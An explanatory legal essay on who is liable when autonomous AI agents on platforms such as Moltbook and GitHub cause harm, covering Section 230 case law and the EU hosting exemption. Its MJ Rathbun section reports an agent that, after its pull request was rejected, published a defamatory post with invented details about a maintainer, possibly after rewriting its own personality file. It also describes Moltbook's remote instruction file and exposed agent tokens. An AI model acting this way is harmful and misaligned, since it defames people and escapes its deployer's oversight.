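# Legal responsibility for harms done through platforms full of autonomous AI agents

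## Who is involved when an agent on a platform does harm

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code repository. Since early 2026, some online services, called agent platforms, have hosted large numbers of agents that post, comment and send messages much as people do. When an agent defames somebody, leaks private data or makes a ruinous purchase, the injured person needs to know who has to pay.

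Intermediary liability is the law on when a service is legally responsible for other people's content or conduct that it carries. Legislators wrote most of it with human users in mind. A safe harbour exempts a service from this liability. Some safe harbours are nearly unconditional, while others apply only while the company meets certain conditions, such as promptly removing unlawful material once it knows about it.

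Where no safe harbour applies, the ordinary law of civil wrongs does. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the claimant has to show what a careful person in the defendant's place would have done differently. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable whether or not anyone was careless, as manufacturers often are for defective products.

### Moltbook

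The best-known agent platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents write posts, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted his own agent to do more than answer his email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend their spare time. Schlicht has said that he wrote none of the code.

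Many agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger that was earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw is an agent framework, which turns a language model into an agent by giving it memory, tools and a schedule. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality in ordinary English, and both the user and the agent can edit it.

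*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's site. The agent uses the commands in the file to save a set of instructions on the owner's machine, register an account and start reading and posting. It then sends the owner a claim link, and the owner posts a tweet to verify ownership. One of the saved instructions adds a periodic task for the agent, which is to fetch another file from moltbook.com and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last visit.

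From then on the agent comes back by itself. The set-up also lets Moltbook's owner send instructions that its users will carry out automatically, which the owner of an ordinary forum cannot do. Willison worried about what would happen if the owner abused this ability or an intruder took over the site. The ability also matters for liability, because a company that can steer its users is harder to describe as a passive carrier of what they write.

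Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. Its home page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January and more than 1.6 million six days later. Between those dates, the cloud security company Wiz examined the database, and it reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, roughly 88 each. Sign-ups had no rate limit, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were still in the total, the average for everybody else falls to about 30. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) later analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* and found about 185,000 active agents. This count is more useful for questions of harm, because accounts that never post don't harm anyone.

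Nagli and his colleagues, like anyone else, could read the database because the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key. Such keys are normally harmless because access rules on the database limit what they can reach, but Moltbook had no such rules. According to Wiz, the key gave access to 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The researchers also altered a live post to prove that they could. They contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the last hole was closed a little over three hours later, after several rounds of repair. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made the flaw public, and Schlicht reset every agent's key.

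The leak of addresses and messages was itself a harm, and the company's carelessness caused it. A safe harbour for other people's content gives little help against a claim over such a leak. The open tokens also make authorship hard to prove, since a post under an agent's name during those days is weak evidence that the agent wrote it. The repair did not fully solve this problem, because Wiz found that Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a human used the flaw to stage the post that most alarmed the public, in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language.

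Even so, Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Neither side disclosed the price. The founders were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. OpenAI had hired Steinberger a month earlier, and OpenClaw continues as an open-source project with OpenAI's backing. The sale makes a large practical difference to a claimant, because the platform now belongs to one of the largest companies in the world instead of a start-up that was only a few weeks old in February.

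In August, Rheingold (2026) drew attention to 1F916, another public forum for agents like Moltbook. It has no login or accounts. An agent is identified only by a key, and no human vouches for it, whereas Moltbook asks a human to do so with a tweet. According to 1F916's front page, nothing stops a human from posting there by hand.

### Five parties, four arrangements

Almost any harm through an agent platform involves five parties. The platform company runs the service. It can delete posts and close accounts, but it often cannot see an agent's instructions or which model the agent uses. The deployer is the person or firm that starts the agent and can stop it; Moltbook's "owners" are deployers. The model provider is the firm whose AI model generates the agent's words and decisions. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also watch for misuse when the model runs on the provider's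 own servers, but not when somebody downloads an open model and runs it at home.

The framework author writes the software that turns the model into an agent and chooses its defaults, including whether an agent may rewrite its own personality file, but has little control over copies after release. The last party is the victim, who may never have visited the platform or agreed to anyone's terms of service. The agent is not listed because American, EU and British law do not treat software as a person that can own money or be sued.

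One firm can fill several of these roles at once, and the combination affects which rules apply to it. Four arrangements need separate treatment.

(A) Deployers bring outside agents to post on a platform, and the models usually come from other firms. Moltbook and 1F916 work this way. Here the platform company most resembles a traditional intermediary that hosts material others supply.

(B) Users design personas that run on the platform's own model. On Character.AI, for example, a user writes a character's name, history and manner, and the company's model produces the character's lines. The platform company is also the model provider, and the user controls much less than a deployer on Moltbook does.

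(C) The platform runs its own agent among its users, as X does with Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to posts. The platform company is then also the deployer and often the model provider, while the user contributes at most a prompt.

(D) An agent enters a service that did not invite it. For example, a shopping agent might log in to a store whose terms forbid automated buyers. The company running the service may itself be the victim.

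### The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a private individual who had turned down its work. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* puts the library's downloads at about 130 million a month. The project is on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to each other's projects through pull requests. An account named crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, opened pull request 31132 with a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed it on Tuesday 10 February.

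Matplotlib's policy requires every code contribution to have a human behind it who can show they understand it. The maintainers adopted the rule because AI-written submissions were taking up their time. Shambaugh had another reason to reject the agent's change. He had written up the task as an exercise for newcomers, which he says took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging from anyone.

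The agent replied under the closed request with a link to a post on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post, about 1,100 words long, drew on Shambaugh's record of contributions and on personal information from the wider internet, and it presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and attributed the rejection to insecurity, claiming that he feared an AI could replace him and was protecting a "little fiefdom". The blog had a github.io address (Willison, 2026), so GitHub hosted both the post and the comment linking to it.

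On the Wednesday, an apology appeared on the blog, conceding that the agent had "crossed a line". The attack was later taken down, but The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) could not establish whether the agent, its deployer or GitHub had removed it. GitHub told The Register that its terms allow a "machine account" if a person with a valid email address accepts responsibility for what the account does. The Register also messaged the agent's address but got no reply.

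The damage is hard to measure. Shambaugh at first called the attack ineffectual, but he changed his mind within days because, by his own rough count, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh observes that this second wrong had a named publisher with a reputation to protect, and readers knew whom to blame. Nobody had yet taken responsibility for the agent, MJ Rathbun.

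The deployer came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's blog. Shambaugh reproduces the account. The deployer described the agent as a kind of social experiment, meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, with its own accounts, which protected the deployer's personal data. The deployer switched between models from several providers, which meant that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

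The deployer supervised the agent only lightly. The deployer had instructed it to check GitHub for mentions on a schedule, open pull requests, respond to comments and blog often about its work. After that, the deployer's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the deployer usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" once complaints came in. In the account, the deployer gave no reason for leaving the agent running for another six days. Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and crabby-rathbun then stopped being active on GitHub.

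The deployer also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It includes instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and, under "Don't stand down", push back when humans or AI try to intimidate the agent. Its one rule of conduct is not to be an "asshole" or leak private matters, and everything else is allowed. The file contains no jailbreak, which is trick wording used to get round a model's safety training. Some of the text comes from OpenClaw's standard template, including the line inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The deployer did not know when two of the more combative passages were added or changed, so the agent may have written them.

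It is still uncertain how far the agent acted alone. GitHub's records show it active at regular intervals for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence of autonomy. The activity does show that software was doing the work, since no person keeps up that rhythm, but the deployer could have messaged the agent at any point during those hours, and no log of such messages is public.

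Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the deployer's instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or knowingly approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He supports the first explanation with the speed of the research, the difference in style between the agent's posts and the deployer's, and the apology, which doesn't fit well with a prank. Against it, he lists the deployer's anonymity, the six-day delay and the possibility that the published file was fabricated.

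Others were more doubtful. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers have an incentive to find machine autonomy because such findings attract attention and funding. That incentive is a fair reason to double-check the evidence, but it does not explain the activity records, and Shambaugh already puts the chance that a human was behind the attack at one in four.

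The deployer's liability differs sharply between the scenarios. Someone who ordered the attack committed an intentional wrong and used the agent as a tool. Within the 75%, Shambaugh separates cases where the deployer wrote a combative personality file from cases where the agent drifted into one by editing itself. He attributes the first to "negligence / apathy", and a court would similarly ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen trouble from those instructions. The particular harm is harder to foresee when the agent edited itself, and the claimant would have to argue that it was careless to leave an agent unwatched with the power to rewrite its own instructions.

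The other parties are easier to place. GitHub was the platform company in arrangement A, because it permits machine accounts and hosts what they post. Matplotlib was closer to arrangement D, because the agent came to the project in breach of a rule the maintainers had already made. The model providers remain unnamed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers of the system. OpenClaw fits that description because it is the framework. Moltbook's connection is weak. The deployer said that the agent had spent some time there early on, but the attack appeared elsewhere.

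## United States: when Section 230 protects a platform that hosts agents

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main American safe harbour for services that carry other people's words. Congress enacted it in 1996 because courts had held services liable for offensive posts they left up after voluntarily removing others. Those decisions made it safer for a company not to moderate at all. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts this history in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A company keeps the protection even if it leaves a post up after somebody complains, so Section 230 is much stronger than a conditional safe harbour.

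### The three elements

Section 230's central sentence gives a company a defence when it runs an "interactive computer service", the claim treats it as the "publisher or speaker" of information, and that information came from "another information content provider". The sentence protects users of such a service in the same way.

Agent platforms easily meet the first element, which is being an interactive computer service. *47 USCS § 230* defines this as one that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Moltbook, GitHub and X do this. Even if a court refused to count agents as users, the deployers who register them and the people who read their posts would qualify.

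The second element depends on the claim, so the Ninth Circuit looks separately at the duty the company allegedly broke in each one. If that duty would require the company to monitor what third parties post, Section 230 bars the claim. The protection covers every decision to post, edit or remove material that comes entirely from others. A defamation claim against Moltbook for leaving up an agent's post would therefore fail if the agent's words came from someone other than Moltbook. Section 230 would not bar a claim over the exposed email addresses on this ground, because Moltbook could have put access rules on its database without reading any posts.

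Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, or certain sex-trafficking claims. It does override inconsistent state law, and most defamation and negligence claims arise under state law.

The central sentence also protects a "user", which gives deployers a possible defence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that the statute protects individuals who forward other people's emails or host comments on their blogs. A deployer whose agent reposts somebody else's accusation could try the same defence for the repost, but not for anything the agent added.

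### Who provides the words an agent writes

The third element is hard to apply to agents. The statute defines an information content provider as any "person or entity" that is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information available online. When a person types a post, that person is clearly a provider. An agent is not a legal person, so a court has to look for a person or entity behind it that is responsible for the post.

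The deployer is the most natural candidate for the "information content provider" of an agent's posts. MJ Rathbun's deployer gave the agent its accounts, told it to blog often and kept it running with a combative personality file. Section 230's definition covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing the content, even if they did not choose the words or read them before publication.

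The company that supplies the model may also count as an "information content provider" of the post under Section 230, because its model generated the text. The platform company counts as one only if it helped to create or develop the post. A post can have more than one information content provider, and the platform company keeps its Section 230 defence as long as it is not one of them.

The remaining possibility is that nobody qualifies as the "other" provider. If an agent decided by itself to write an attack, and no human is even partly responsible for the text, the platform loses its defence. This result would be strange, because a host would have less protection the more independently an agent behaved, even though the host's own conduct hadn't changed.

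*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives a reason to reject this answer. Hilbert argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of a machine-learning system. They choose what it optimises, what data it learns from, where it runs and with what safeguards, what to ask it, and whether to correct it after release. On his account, the output combines the intentions of all these people and does not express those of any single speaker.

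Hilbert writes about accountability in general, not this definition, but his account fits the phrase "in whole or in part" well. It is less convincing for an agent that has rewritten its own instructions many times, though even then somebody installed software that allowed the rewriting and left it on. Courts will probably find a provider, and the deployer will usually be the easiest to identify.

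### Material contribution

A platform company can lose its Section 230 defence if it participates too much in creating a post. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (Ninth Circuit, 2008), the site required people to answer discriminatory questions to build their housing profiles, and also gave them an open-ended "Additional Comments" box. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* that the court denied protection for the compulsory questions but kept it for the box, because its prompt was generic and did not encourage anything illegal.

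The court's test was whether the site had helped to develop the content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2008). General improvements to the content do not meet this test. A platform that corrects the spelling in a defamatory post has not helped to make it defamatory, but a platform that inserts the false accusation has. A single site can be only a host for some of its content and a provider of the rest.

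*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019) shows what remains protected. A mother sued the operator of Experience Project, a website where people anonymously shared their experiences in groups, after her son died following a drug deal that began there. She argued that the site's features had facilitated illegal sales. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim because, as the Northern District of California summarises in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the features were tools that helped others to communicate and were "not content in and of themselves". The users' anonymity did not remove the defence, which helps a platform that cannot identify an agent's deployer.

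In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same appeals court applied this reasoning to a dating app. An underage boy had been assaulted by men he met on the app, and he blamed it for failing to suppress matches between adults and children. The court treated the matching features as neutral and barred most of his claims. It also held that the app had no duty to warn him merely because third parties used the service illegally.

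In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, the Fourth Circuit focused on how the company processed public records it had taken from elsewhere. Villanueva explains that the court allowed the claims because this processing, not the original records, had allegedly introduced the inaccuracies. An AI model that turns an accurate thread into an inaccurate summary resembles this company more than it resembles Experience Project.

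The Third Circuit reasoned differently in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended her a video of a choking "challenge". The court held that the algorithm's selection of material was TikTok's own expression, so a claim about the recommendation did not concern only other people's information. It did not need to find that TikTok had altered the video. According to Hilbert, the Supreme Court has not yet resolved the resulting split among three appeals courts.

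The split could decide a case about an agent platform. If Moltbook's software pushed a defamatory post to the top of every feed, the Ninth Circuit would probably treat the software as a neutral tool, while a federal court in Pennsylvania would have to consider whether the ranking was Moltbook's own expression. Moltbook could argue that the ranking is based on agents' votes and so expresses their preferences. *Anderson* does not settle how much of the selection a company has to do itself for the result to count as its own expression.

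### Bouck and Suddeth

On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California ruled on two suits against Meta about similar frauds and reached opposite results. In both, scammers used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where they promoted a Chinese penny stock. After buying pushed up the price, the scammers sold their shares and the price collapsed.

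The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by investors who had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. Their complaint described three of Meta's advertising tools. Flexible Format chose an ad's images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative combined the advertiser's pictures, text and audio into versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The investors alleged that the scammers used these tools to make many versions of their ads, including at least 86 that featured Savita Subramanian of Bank of America.

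Seeborg held that, if the allegations were true, Meta had contributed materially to the ads' illegality, because false statements made the ads illegal and Meta's AI had allegedly written some of those statements. He cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced ads with that claim, but it also wrote a new ad, in language the journalist had not supplied, that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady weekly income from a "proven system".

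Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything offensive. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that Seeborg's ruling distinguished between structuring the information that users provide and creating "the information itself". He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but he considered the language "still the creation of Meta".

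The investors also accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, which in California requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Meta argued that it had no such knowledge because its ad review relied heavily on automated systems. Seeborg called this argument "confounding". He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use software for the first check and could not claim ignorance for that reason when the ads were obviously absurd. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool for such an ad.

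These remarks concern the knowledge that a claimant must prove once Section 230 does not apply. They do not mean that a platform loses the safe harbour by automating moderation. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises them as a superficial answer to when a machine "knows" something. He objects that if Seeborg meant instead that Meta had deliberately avoided knowing, he should have examined whether handing review to software deserves to be condemned as deliberate avoidance. The objection is a good one, because a filter may process a fraudulent ad without classifying it as fraudulent, and a company that screens millions of ads cannot have a person read each one. Seeborg's reasoning works best for ads as obvious as these.

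In *Suddeth*, the claimants were financial professionals whose names and faces the scammers had used. They argued that Meta had "developed" the false message by amplifying it with its targeting algorithms, but did not allege that Meta had helped to make the ads. Judge Seeborg of the Northern District of California followed *Dyroff* and *Grindr* and dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it. He held that amplification was only a form of facilitation, and that the scammers alone had chosen to use the claimants' likenesses and lie about their endorsements.

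The professionals tried several ways around the defence that the victim of an impersonating agent might also try. They relied on the exception for intellectual property, but in the Ninth Circuit it covers only established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. State-law claims over the use of a person's name and face do not qualify, and neither did their federal claim for false endorsement. Their argument that Meta should have warned people about known scams failed for the same reason as in *Grindr*. They also sued for breach of contract, but Meta's terms, which forbade fraudulent ads and expressed an aim to remove them, did not promise to do anything specific.

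The claimants later dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp chats, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). Meta called this concession "fatal", and Seeborg heard arguments on Meta's new motion to dismiss in early August.

On 11 June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the lies that led people to buy shares. Goldman explains that this same theory made the suit a securities case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground in July.

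The June dismissal would not help a company whose AI had defamed somebody, since no securities would be involved. But the March ruling on Section 230 is weak authority. Seeborg assumed that the allegations were true and made no findings about who wrote which words. The law firm Katten notes in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that his decision does not bind other courts. The Ninth Circuit may never affirm it. Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision on fake cryptocurrency ads. According to American Banker, that case has reached discovery, in which the parties must hand over documents and give testimony, so it may produce better evidence.

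### Whether generated text is the company's own

A broad reading of *Bouck* would end Section 230 protection for most text that a platform's own AI writes. Goldman suggests one such reading, under which the defence covers output that repeats a source or the user's words verbatim but not anything new that the model adds. *Henderson* supports this view, since a company is responsible for errors it introduces while processing other people's information.

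Companies have a serious argument that a model is a tool like the features in *Dyroff*, because it writes nothing until somebody prompts it and will produce an honest ad for a legitimate business as readily as a dishonest one for a scammer. The definitions in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) give this argument some textual support. Under them, an "interactive computer service" includes any provider of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or that organise or translate it. A model that summarises a discussion arguably digests content in this sense.

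The definition helps to show that the company runs a protected kind of service, but the company is protected only if someone else provided the information. The definition's list of tools also does not include writing something new. The user's prompt explains why the model wrote about a topic, but it does not show that the user supplied the false statement about it.

The material-contribution test is a sensible middle position. Suppose a deployer gives a platform's writing tool a false accusation against a neighbour and the tool improves the grammar. The platform has a good argument for protection because the deployer provided what makes the text unlawful. If the deployer asks for a lively post about the neighbour and the tool invents a criminal record, the platform's argument is weak. Many real cases will fall between these examples, because a model that rewrites an accusation may also make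 it more specific or more credible.

*Forrest* is harder to fit into this scheme. Seeborg read it as accepting that a company contributes to an ad's illegality merely by optimising its appearance to attract attention, but in *Suddeth* he found that optimising an ad's distribution was neutral. Either can help a fraud succeed without changing its false claims. If courts extend *Forrest*, platforms could lose protection for ordinary formatting tools.

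### Claims about design

Some claimants avoid the dispute over authorship by bringing a design claim, alleging that the company built a dangerous product and could have made it safer without policing what people wrote. The Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said encouraged reckless driving. Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring anybody's messages, so the claim did not treat it as a publisher.

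A Los Angeles jury took this theory much further on 25 March 2026, the day after *Bouck* and *Suddeth*. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that a childhood addiction to Instagram and YouTube had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation. Meta was to pay 70% of it and YouTube 30%, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, and it added $3 million in punitive damages.

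After the trial, Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platform itself (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some force, because few people would scroll through a feed without content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected it on 9 June and refused a new trial. She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that jurors were repeatedly instructed not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

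Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict could influence thousands of similar suits, but an appeals court may interpret Section 230 differently.

In the parallel federal litigation, the trial court has assessed the platforms' features one at a time, barring claims to the extent that they targeted Meta's role as a publisher of third-party content and letting others proceed. The judge described Section 230 as "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims by states and school districts. Plaintiffs therefore cannot avoid the defence just by calling a feature a design defect.

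A claimant could challenge several features of Moltbook's design, including unlimited registration, weak checks on who is an agent and recurring instructions to agents. Moltbook could have changed all of these without reading any posts. A claim that unlimited registration let one deployer flood a victim with thousands of messages looks promising, because a cap on registrations would have reduced the harm whatever the messages contained.

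The claim is weaker when the harm comes from the content of a single post. If an agent defames somebody once, a limit on registrations might not have prevented it, and the court may suspect that the claimant really wants Moltbook to filter what agents write. *Grindr* supports that suspicion, since the boy in that case also complained of missing safeguards. No court has yet drawn this distinction among the features of an agent platform.

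### A defence to liability and not an immunity from suit

A defence protects a company less if it takes years in court to succeed. Meta tried to have the Ninth Circuit review the federal design rulings before any trial. Parties in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal, but the collateral order doctrine allows a few exceptions. The order must conclusively settle an important issue that is separate from the merits, and an appeal after final judgment must be too late to protect the right involved.

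The last condition mattered most. Immunity from suit is a right not to stand trial, which an appeal after trial cannot restore. A defence to liability protects the defendant only from losing, so an appeals court can still correct an error after trial by reversing the judgment. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and dismissed Meta's appeal without deciding whether the statute barred the underlying claims.

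Meta had relied on a provision that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. It argued that the first half must prevent suits, because the second half would be redundant if the first only protected companies from liability. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the court, replied that the first half might cover requests for injunctions and the second half orders by state agencies, and that Congress may also have repeated itself to be safe. She added that Congress knows how to create an immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to, and cited other statutes that use those words. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

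Cope (2026), writing for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services without Meta's money will now have to pay to fight suits that Section 230 ultimately defeats. She expects some of them to remove lawful speech in response to baseless threats. She also notes that the judges in *Roommates.com* wanted the statute to protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The August opinion cites *Roommates.com* several times without discussing that passage. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, presents the outcome as a blow to the technology giants in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

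Cope's concern is real, but the ruling adds costs only for companies whose motions to dismiss fail. A judge can still dismiss a case at the outset, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. A company that loses its motion can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, although Meta asked once in this litigation and the judge refused.

Those are likely to be companies with AI tools of their own. The defendant has to prove a Section 230 defence, so a claimant can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put the defence in doubt. After *Bouck*, it may be enough to allege that the platform's AI wrote some of the harmful words. The company then faces discovery and perhaps a trial before an appeals court has to consider its argument. For a firm as small as Moltbook was in February 2026, the expense alone could be a reason to settle.

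### Moltbook, Character.AI, Grok and GitHub

Moltbook has a strong Section 230 defence for ordinary posts by outside agents (arrangement A). Villanueva considers a platform's position strongest when a user makes an image with an outside AI tool and then posts it. An agent's post is similar because it also comes from outside the platform, supplied by the deployer and the model provider. *Dyroff* suggests that Moltbook's comment and voting features are neutral, and *Suddeth* protects amplification. Those rulings all involved human users, so applying them to agents that post by themselves is an inference, though a modest one.

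The instruction file makes Moltbook's Section 230 protection less secure than an ordinary forum's. If the file only tells agents to read, comment and post, it resembles the generic "Additional Comments" box in *Roommates.com*. If it told them to write exposés of named people or share their owners' private details, Moltbook would risk losing that protection. Moltbook also wrote the file, so Section 230 would not cover a claim that an instruction in the file caused an agent to damage its owner's computer.

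Meta's ownership creates another difficulty because Meta also develops AI models, and some deployers may run their agents on them. A claimant could argue that Meta is then partly responsible for creating the posts and is no longer hosting information from "another" provider. Meta would reply that the deployer chose the model and gave it its task. That reply is more convincing if the deployer downloaded and altered the model than if Meta generated every word on its own servers. None of the rulings discussed here decides the point.

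The company that runs 1F916, the forum without accounts, can't name a post's deployer, but it still has to prove that somebody else provided the post. Records showing that the text came from outside should be enough in most cases, because the statute requires another provider but doesn't require the platform to know who that is. A court that accepted the "nobody" answer would disagree, and a platform like 1F916 would be the first to lose protection.

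Character.AI, an example of arrangement B, has a much weaker defence. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the user's description of a character is inspiration, and the company creates the lines its model writes. Character.AI could still claim protection for text that a user wrote and it displayed unchanged, such as a defamatory description on a character's public page. The comparison with *Bouck* is an inference from a preliminary ruling about ads. Suits over a model's own output also raise questions of product liability and free speech that fall outside Section 230.

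The defence is weakest for an agent the platform runs itself, as X does with Grok in arrangement C. If a user asks Grok whether a war video is genuine and Grok wrongly calls it a fake, Grok wrote that answer, even though the video came from a user. X can argue that Grok is a neutral tool when it only repeats the question or displays outside reporting. Villanueva thinks this argument weakens once the model writes the answer people rely on, and he finds *Henderson* the most instructive comparison. He notes that no court has yet stated a clear rule for this situation. X would have a better case if a user tricked Grok into repeating a specific lie, since the lie would have come from the user.

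GitHub's position in the MJ Rathbun incident is close to Moltbook's. Shambaugh reports nothing to suggest that GitHub wrote or shaped the agent's post or the comment linking to it. GitHub's decision to permit machine accounts does not weaken its position. It requires a person to accept responsibility for each one, which if anything helps it show that someone else provided the content. After *Suddeth*, a victim would also struggle to show that GitHub promised in its terms to police what such accounts do.

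Which of Shambaugh's three explanations of the attack is correct matters a lot for the deployer's liability but very little for GitHub's, because in all three the words came from outside GitHub. A defamation claim against GitHub would probably fail even if Shambaugh had reported the post and GitHub had left it up, because Section 230 protects the decision not to remove third-party content.

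## European Union: when the hosting exemption covers what agents post

Under EU law, GitHub would risk liability by ignoring a well-founded complaint about MJ Rathbun's attack. The EU's main safe harbour for user content, the hosting exemption in the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), frees a company from liability for what users store on its service. The company loses that protection for an unlawful item if it learns of the item and doesn't promptly remove it.

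The exemption comes from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the DSA kept it almost unchanged. Most rulings on it by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, concern the older text. Two of those rulings, from the summer of 2026, made the exemption much less secure.

A company without the exemption is not automatically liable. *EU* (Church, 2026) gives the example of a defamatory social media post, where a national court would still have to decide whether the platform counts as a "publisher" under that country's law. The DSA also covers companies based outside the EU if they have a substantial connection to it, such as a significant number of users there. Being accessible from the EU is not enough, so a small forum like 1F916 may fall outside the DSA.

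### Who provides an agent's post

Article 3 defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a "recipient of the service" at that recipient's request. If it also spreads the information to the public, it is an online platform and has extra duties. Articles 4 and 5 cover services that only transmit information or store it briefly to speed up transmission, so they don't cover forums.

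The law firm Hannes Snellman quotes the definition of a recipient as "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service". An agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so the exemption covers its posts only if such a person provided them.

The deployer is the obvious candidate for the recipient of the service. A newspaper whose software posts every new headline is plainly using the service, even though no editor approves each post. A deployer does much the same with less control over the wording, and the definition does not require recipients to write or read what they make accessible.

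The requirement that the recipient *request* the storage is harder to meet. MJ Rathbun's deployer told the agent to blog often, which is a general request that covers the attack even if the deployer never saw it. It would be harder to argue that someone requested the storage if they set up an agent to fix bugs and it opened a Moltbook account on its own.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that only the human user has "goal autonomy", while the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose the means. On this view, a post is a means to a goal that the deployer set. They also warn that the law does not hold people responsible for everything their tools do, because responsibility depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took.

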